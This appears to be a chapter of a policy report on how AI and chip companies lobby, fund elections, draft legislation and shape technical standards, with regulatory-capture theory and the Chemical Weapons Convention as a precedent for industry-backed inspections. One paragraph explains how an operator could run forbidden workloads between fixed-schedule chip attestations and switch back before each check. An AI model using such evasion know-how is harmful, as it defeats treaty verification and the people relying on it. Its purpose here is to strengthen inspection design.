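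Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. In 2025 Meta reported $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon reported $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Anthropic's quarterly reports, listed by LegiList, add up to $3.13 million, and OpenAI spent about as much.

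| Company | January–March 2026 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of these figures come from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight (2026) reproduces its first-quarter numbers. Amazon's figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026). Axios gives a lower first-quarter figure for Google, $2.9 million, probably because it leaves out some of Alphabet's filings.

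Meta again spent the most on lobbying of the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals for these three companies are higher than those in the table, so its growth rates are more useful here than its dollar amounts.

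These sums are small compared with what a verification rule could cost. The chipmaker in the earlier invented example stood to lose $600 million a year in sales. Spending $5 million a year on lobbying, about Nvidia's current rate, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a rule by one percentage point.

Blocking a treaty in the Senate also takes fewer allies than passing a law. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it.

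Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the Chip Security Act, and so does Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025, as quoted by Quiver Quantitative. Neither report shows what the company asked for, whether it supported or opposed the bill, or how much it spent lobbying on it. Anthropic's report also covers health care, energy, child safety and the annual defense bill, but lists no treaty. It would therefore be wrong to describe the $2 million as spending on verification, let alone on an international agreement.

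### Ministries and trade associations

A company that fails to persuade Congress can still block a measure by winning White House support. In 2025, supporters of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China, tried to attach it to the defense bill. According to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, Nvidia opposed the measure, the White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against it, and it was left out of the bill. This hurt some hyperscalers, which are Nvidia's largest customers and would have had first access to chips.

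A year after Nvidia's success, Congress is close to passing stricter chip measures that the company has lobbied against. The GAIN dispute also shows that chipmakers and cloud providers may not share a position on a treaty, because a rule that reduces chipmakers' foreign sales might improve cloud providers' supply of chips.

Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and avoid taking a position under their own names. Nvidia lists itself as a member of TechNet and the technology association ITI. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter, according to Issue One. Members may privately disagree with their association, as Nvidia reportedly did over chip tracking. A negotiator who receives an association's letter should therefore ask its largest members separately whether they agree with it.

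### Election spending

Quartz reports that by July 2026, AI companies and their investors had committed at least $265 million to influence the midterm elections through super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main backers | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million pledged at its launch in 2025 | One light federal standard in place of state rules |
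| American Technology Excellence Project and Meta California | Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | Candidates friendly to AI development |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million from Anthropic | Stronger AI safeguards |

Issue One (2025) reports the Meta pledge, and *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports the Anthropic figure. Anthropic's two donations total about twenty times what it reported spending on lobbying in the second quarter. *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to both parties and relies on employees' contributions of up to $5,000 a year each.

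The two sides fought most directly over a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Groups tied to Anthropic backed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, with a $10 million effort that included $3 million from Public First Action. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher.

One primary is not enough evidence to tell whether the money decided the result. The spending may still influence other politicians, because a legislator considering a strict inspection law now knows that sponsoring it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The Democrats' victory in both houses in November is even weaker evidence about the effect of AI money, since Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties.

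Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million is an exception. The company also supports the AI safety provisions of a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI has objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. However, a company can support regulation in general and still favor some rules over others, and Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill shows how much depends on the wording.

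### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework under which governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and fine companies in proportion to their global revenue. It would apply only to large developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it confidentially to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe its main terms:

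- **Evaluators.** Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Labs could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it after completing the assessment.
- **Blocking models.** The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator.
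- **State laws.** The bill would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that sets standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that without such standards, auditors will compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm a block might cause the developer, users and the public, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

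Some of the criticism also applies to the rival bill, FRONTIER, which would override state laws on frontier AI. Its June draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim thinks Anthropic's text was better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

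Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating labs' ability to shut models down. He was open to reconsidering the damage thresholds, which came from California law, but defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse.

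Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the lab might be the government's only source of information inside the lab. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the draft, that his staff had gone beyond what he intended, and that the language on state laws was too broad. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

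The draft dealt with domestic safety rules, but a law implementing a treaty would need sections on the same subjects. If Congress copied Anthropic's section on blocking models, the law could not enforce a cap on training, because a court would have to let a lab exceed the cap even tenfold if doing so posed no imminent risk. Inspectors would also need the court to give their findings some weight, especially if the evidence was too secret for a public hearing.

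The episode also shows how easily a company can get its wording to Congress. Legislators asked for text, and Anthropic had people who could write it. Outsiders could object to particular clauses only because someone leaked the text.

### Technical standards

A treaty might depend on technical standards that few people outside the industry read. For example, negotiators could agree that chips must provide "reliable attestation" and leave engineers to define the term.

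The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an architecture for remote attestation in 2023. Its five authors included engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei. The architecture defines three main roles. An attester, such as a chip, produces evidence about its condition. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer. A relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

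A treaty would have to assign these roles. If the chipmaker acted as verifier, inspectors would learn only whether a chip had passed. If the inspectors acted as verifier, they would also see the evidence, though they might still depend on the chipmaker for the reference values. Both arrangements follow the standard, so a chipmaker could gain a great deal of control over inspections without breaking any rule or hiding anything.

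The timing of checks matters just as much. If a standard required each chip to send a signed statement every six hours on a fixed schedule, an operator could run forbidden software in between and switch back a few minutes before each statement was due. Requests at random times would make that much riskier, but they would also interrupt customers' work, so a cloud provider would have a legitimate commercial reason to argue for the fixed schedule.

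Companies dominate the groups that write these specifications. AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group, which specifies the security chips found in most personal computers. Alibaba, Google, Huawei, Intel and Microsoft were among the founding members of the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019. American and Chinese firms therefore have experience agreeing on such specifications, which should help a treaty. But the companies wrote them for owners who want to prove something about their own machines, and inspectors need methods that also work when the owner has something to hide.

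The best evidence on who sits on standards committees comes from Europe, where the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts one of these standards, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, while far fewer represented civil society groups.

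Membership counts do not show who wrote which clause, or whether company engineers argued for weaker rules. Some of the imbalance is hard to avoid, since companies employ most of the people who know the technology and can pay them to attend years of meetings. An inspectorate that wanted random requests in an attestation standard would have to send its own engineers to ask for them.

### Seats at international talks

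Companies already take part in international discussions of AI. When the UN set up a 39-member advisory body in October 2023, James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and the members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. In its final report in 2024, the body did not recommend creating an international AI agency at that stage, but it accepted that an institution with verification powers might become necessary if the risks grew. No public evidence shows that the company members were responsible for that choice, and many governments were unenthusiastic about a new agency.

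Ministers, executives from American labs, Alibaba and Tencent all attended the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. One of the main results of the Seoul summit the following year was a set of commitments signed by companies. Governments had good reason to involve the companies, since the commitments concerned the companies' own models.

AI labs have also taken part in unofficial talks between the United States and China. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Such meetings let engineers test ideas before governments commit to them. Through them, a lab may also hear about a verification proposal, and comment on it, long before the legislators who would vote on it.

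Company access to the official US-China dialogue is less clear, because the two governments have not said who will staff their incident channel. Executives can still reach politicians informally, as Zuckerberg did before the White House accord.

### When governments direct companies

Influence also runs from governments to companies. Axios reports in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that the June export directive that took Anthropic's models offline set off a scramble to negotiate, and that the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model. President Trump has asked companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models before release. A company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its market may not feel free to refuse.

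Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 26% between the first and second quarters, and some of that increase was probably defensive. Its second-quarter report lists "supply chain risk", the label the Pentagon gave the company after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Hashim describes the draft bill as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. That motive would explain why the draft made it so hard for officials to block a model, but the clause would still be poorly suited to enforcing a treaty.

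Government pressure makes companies' technical advice harder to interpret. If Nvidia told negotiators that a tracking method was unworkable, it might be protecting its sales or repeating an objection that the US government preferred not to make openly. The Chinese government could ask Huawei or Alibaba to raise objections on its behalf, and could present a military secret as a company's trade secret.

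## When does industry influence become regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers a rule or a regulator away from the public purpose and towards its own interest. An Nvidia engineer who helps write an inspection rule may make it work better or skew it in Nvidia's favour. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to prove capture.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

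In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. The idea of regulatory capture is now closely identified with him, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Government money draws in new firms that take a share of it, so he expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. In AI, licensing data centers could limit entry, and a ban on publishing model weights could protect closed labs from open-weight substitutes.

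One of Stigler's examples involves a technical threshold. In the early 1930s, every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the lower limit makes sense only as protection for the railways.

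States set looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with good roads suggests that legislators also cared about road damage, though Stigler noted that states might have built better roads because trucks were valuable there.

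Regulation does not always favor large firms. Under US oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers might likewise result partly from their political strength.

### Purpose, shift and intent

Stigler thought researchers should work out what a rule was for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone looking for a winner will find one. They would require three things from anyone who claims capture:

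- an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purpose that legislators wrote into the law. A treaty's stated purpose, such as preventing training runs above 10²⁵ operations, could be used the same way.

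Carpenter and Moss use a US limit on cotton dust in factories to show why a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it. He presumed they liked the barrier it posed to newcomers. But the firms had already paid to comply, so they had little to gain from a change. Carpenter and Moss add that inertia and public support help keep rules in place.

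A lab's support for inspections is also weak evidence of capture. Suppose the lab would support 90% of captured rules and 60% of sound ones, and that 30% of proposed rules are captured. Learning that it supports a rule raises the chance that the rule is captured only from 30% to 39%. If it would support both kinds equally often, the chance would stay at 30%.

The revisions to the Chip Security Act show how demanding the test is. The bill's purpose is clear, and legislators dropped the mandatory location feature, as chipmakers wanted. But the bill still allows audits, so dropping the feature may not have weakened it, and there is no good evidence that lobbying caused the change. A claim of capture would therefore fail on the second requirement or the third.

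Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a compromised rule is still better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the rule. A verification scheme could become strongly captured by giving false assurance. Suppose governments detect 50% of violations through their own intelligence work. If lobbying weakens an inspectorate until it detects 40%, the inspectorate is still useful as a supplement to that work. But if governments cut their own monitoring because they trust the inspectors, they end up worse off than before the treaty.

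### Dependence on industry information

Regulators may also lose control of a rule because they depend on companies to understand it. Wagner (2010) calls this information capture and focuses mainly on cases where companies send an agency so much technical material that only well-informed insiders can follow the decision and other groups no longer have the resources to take part. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter this material.

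A treaty inspectorate could receive too much information and too little at the same time. A lab might hand over 50,000 pages of chip logs but leave out the two pages that explain its job codes. It could do this without lying, and even without intending to. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture if it were unintentional, but the inspectors would be just as unable to interpret the logs.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information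 capture.

That is reassuring about one fairly open channel. The study counted citations, so it could not show which comments changed a rule, and it did not cover private meetings or drafts like the one Anthropic gave to congressional offices. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests.

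### Six choices in verification design

| Choice | Captured version | Version that reflects expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Just above the largest run an influential lab plans | Based on tests of what models of each size can do |
| Covered sites | Leaves out labs' own research clusters | Leaves out only sites too small to matter |
| Who may inspect | People an industry body approves | Anyone who passes a technical exam, including former lab staff |
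| Who pays | The lab chooses, pays and can dismiss its inspector | Labs pay a set fee, and the treaty body assigns inspectors |
| Required technology | One company's product | An accuracy target that any product may meet |
| Publication | The lab can veto any finding | Inspectors keep code and designs secret but publish their verdict |

Negotiators can check whether a proposed threshold has the same kind of oddity as the Texas truck rule. If a limit depends on something unrelated to danger, such as whether a lab also sells cloud services, someone should have to explain why. A fixed threshold can also come to favour industry over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then three years from now a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. An expert might therefore recommend lowering the threshold each year, even though that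 would bring smaller competitors under the rules.

According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, a June 2026 US executive order required agencies to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process. There are good security reasons to keep tests of dangerous abilities secret, but the secrecy also prevents the public from learning whether the threshold spares a particular company.

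Simple arithmetic can show that a definition of a covered site is too narrow. At the 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 5,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. An industry proposal to exempt sites below 5,000 chips would let a single exempt site break the limit in about two months. With 500 chips the same run would take about 19 months, so that exemption would be easier to defend, provided inspectors could tell if several small sites were working together.

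Hardly anyone outside the industry has the skills inspectors need, so hiring inspectors with industry experience is not a sign of capture. How they are paid deserves more suspicion. Karpf compares evaluators who depend on a lab to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and predicts that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the lab staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires banks to accept supervisors.

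Karpf's argument shows that evaluators have a motive to be lenient, but not that they have acted on it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was critical, even though Anthropic had given METR access. However, Anthropic could have ended that access, and under a treaty a government would have good reason to distrust reports from an inspector the lab could dismiss.

A useful test of a treaty's technology requirement is whether a rival's equally accurate product would meet it. Naming one product may still be reasonable for a year or two if it is the only one anybody has tested. Nvidia's tracking software could be the only tested option, but permanently requiring it would be hard to justify on technical grounds.

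Amodei's September plan comes close to the expert version in what it lets evaluators publish. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), he promised that evaluators could publish key findings about risks, incidents and the access they had or had not received, without editorial control by Anthropic. Reports of refused access are especially useful because they let a foreign government see how much the inspectors missed. The redactions to METR's October assessment show how much a company can still withhold as confidential.

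### Research on AI companies' influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups, and four of the interviews were with people at European or British groups. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

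Experts discussed agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and companies' control of information in 9. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

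The interviewers showed participants a table of possible methods of influence, which may have affected which ones they mentioned. The counts show how often participants mentioned a method, not how well it worked. The interviews took place before the super PACs, the White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill, so experts might be more worried today.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of existing laws. The articles also often contained arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires less of it.

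Birhane and colleagues say the study does not measure how much capture occurs. For example, a company that breaks copyright law counts as an instance even if it has not changed any policy. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of a policy change and of the company's part in it, so the 249 instances are better understood as leads for investigators than as captured rules.

### Sacks and Anthropic

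In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

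Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He said the company preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He also defended its support for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, whose most demanding requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The revenue limit is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a company trying to keep them out of the market would want the law to cover them. It is a weaker answer to concerns about rivals closer to Anthropic's size. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to match them. Karpf, who does not share Sacks's enthusiasm for deregulation, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

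A rule that would force Anthropic to do something new is a more telling case. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would slow Anthropic far more than its current 14-day wait, although Anthropic, as a leading lab, might also gain if everyone slowed down. Sacks did not identify a rule that Anthropic had shifted away from the public interest, so his accusation describes only a possible motive. Someone who was sincerely afraid would have written the same essay.

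### An antitrust exemption for a slowdown

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and labs that agree to slow down could face the same charge. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

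Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on September 18, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow improvements to competing products, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs seek triple damages. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The plaintiffs were paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

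AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The labs can reply that an exemption would let them discuss a real danger without being sued for it. But a broad one could also cover an agreement to delay cheaper products, which would not improve safety.

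Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that limited competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case lost by a professional society that had barred engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe work. Although the Chamber is a business lobby, most of the experts it quoted opposed an exemption that could benefit some of the largest businesses.

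Altman is probably right that labs can do much safety work without an antitrust exemption. But sharing a method for testing models is very different from agreeing on how fast to improve them, and a treaty would reduce the companies' legal risk in making such an agreement. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the slowdown, which they could not say of a limit Congress had written into law. Inspectors would also give the public evidence that labs had restrained dangerous training rather than price competition.

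### Open-weight developers

Developers who publish their model weights say that closed labs are using safety rules against them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, and warned that they would end up controlling AI if open research disappeared. Hassabis disagreed, and said that governments needed to start discussing powerful AI before it arrived. Each man's employer stood to gain from his position, since Meta published its main models and Google kept its best ones closed. Wei and colleagues include LeCun's comments among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests.

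The complaint that regulation is unfair to open developers has sometimes been right about a particular clause. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible once others have copied the weights. The bill's sponsor narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, which dealt with the unfairness without exempting open developers from the rest of the bill. The governor later vetoed the bill for other reasons.

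Developers of open models lobby for favourable rules too. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, took a stake in Mistral, a French company that published its models, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have spared the company some requirements. An exemption for open models could result from capture, just as a ban on them could.

A cap on training would treat developers that publish their models' weights the same as those that don't, since publishing weights does not change how much computing it took to train them. Inspectors could also test a published model without asking for access. Rules on release are harder to judge, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which may justify stricter tests before publication. But a requirement to log every user's requests would rule out open models. Supporters of that requirement should have to show that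 the logs would prevent harm that testing before publication could not.

### Companies that want no verification

Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms weaken a rule or its enforcement in a way that harms the public. They think this accounts for much of the recent concern about capture. Their examples include federal bank regulators who ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Banks have also chosen their legal form or market to get the most lenient regulator. Under an AI treaty, a lab might similarly move its training to the member country with the least demanding inspectors.

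The more likely danger in AI may be that companies weaken rules, rather than use them to keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. If that is right, critics who look only for barriers to entry will miss most of what the industry does to influence regulation. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

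Companies can also delay a rule by asking for more research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels used a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in earlier debates, casting doubt on risks and arguing that there was not yet enough evidence to act. Treaty verification is especially vulnerable to this tactic because much of the technology it needs really is unfinished.

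Corrosive capture can be harder to prove, because when a rule is never adopted, there is no suspicious clause to examine. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg largely wrote, is a plausible case, but critics would also have to show that the administration would otherwise have adopted something stronger. There is better evidence that Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, but people still disagree about whether the act would have served the public.

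Opposition to verification does not prove capture, and neither does support. An AI company could sincerely raise the same objections as the Internet Governance Project, which sells no chips or models. The project doubts that states or companies would open their most advanced technology to inspection, and warns that enforcing a pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

A company's request for more evidence is more credible if the company says what result would change its mind. If Nvidia said it would accept location checks that wrongly flagged fewer than one chip in 1,000, regulators could run a trial and hold Nvidia to that limit.

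## How did the chemical industry come to support the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using chemical weapons. Diplomats in Geneva finished negotiating it in 1992 after about two decades, countries began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. No earlier arms treaty had sent international inspectors into so many private factories. American chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, as AI companies do now, but their main trade association helped write the inspection rules and then campaigned for the treaty.

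### Which plants the convention covers

Inspectors have to visit ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard agent. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes how the convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

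Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard agent, along with their closest ingredients. These chemicals have little or no commercial use, and a country may keep no more than one metric ton of them for medicine, research and developing defenses. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, including phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War. The convention also covers large producers of most other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of those producers could switch to making weapons.

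| Commercial plant | Must report above (a year) | Routine inspections above (a year) | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes, processes or uses Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 kg to 1 ton, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tons | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Makes Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tons | 200 tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Makes other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

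The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A commercial plant receives at most two routine inspections a year. In each country, Schedule 3 plants and other producers of organic chemicals also share an annual limit of 20 inspections, or three plus 5% of the declared sites if that is lower. A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not.

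### From fighting a ban to helping write one

After the First World War, American companies that had made chemical weapons lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced chemical companies that military work could badly damage their image.

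The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting talks on a global ban in 1978. In October 1987 its board formally committed the industry to working for a treaty. Executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials to discuss the draft.

Chemical companies still expected to lose secrets. Much of their know-how consists of small changes in temperature or timing that they cannot patent, or prefer not to patent because a patent would publish them. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the industry association's work on the treaty, said in January 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senator Jesse Helms quoted that remark to the industry eight years later, in a hearing that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published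 as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments on a ban. An international industry group then met negotiators regularly in Geneva, which gave companies a say while the inspection rules could still change. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes these meetings as highly useful.

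The draft convention concentrated inspections on plants making dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. In June 1991 the industry associations proposed opening every plant that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients to random inspection, provided the procedures protected business secrets. This would have shared the burden with foreign competitors and also made it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary plant.

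Negotiators adopted only part of the proposal. The US government had liked it at first but came to worry about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries. On this point, governments did more than companies to keep inspections narrow.

### Trial inspections at working plants

Governments tested the draft rules by inspecting their own factories and military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200 trials worldwide by August 1993. The United States had carried out seven by then, but two were simulations and only four took place at commercial chemical plants. *Industry, business support CWC*, a 1997 White House campaign sheet, credited the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) with "seven full-fledged trial inspections at chemical facilities". That looks exaggerated, unless the association held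 more after 1993.

The first US trial inspection, in February 1989, was at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made an ingredient of nerve agents. Akzo estimated that it cost the company $10,000, for 100 hours of work. Industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would cost the same, since it would involve foreigners and probably different procedures.

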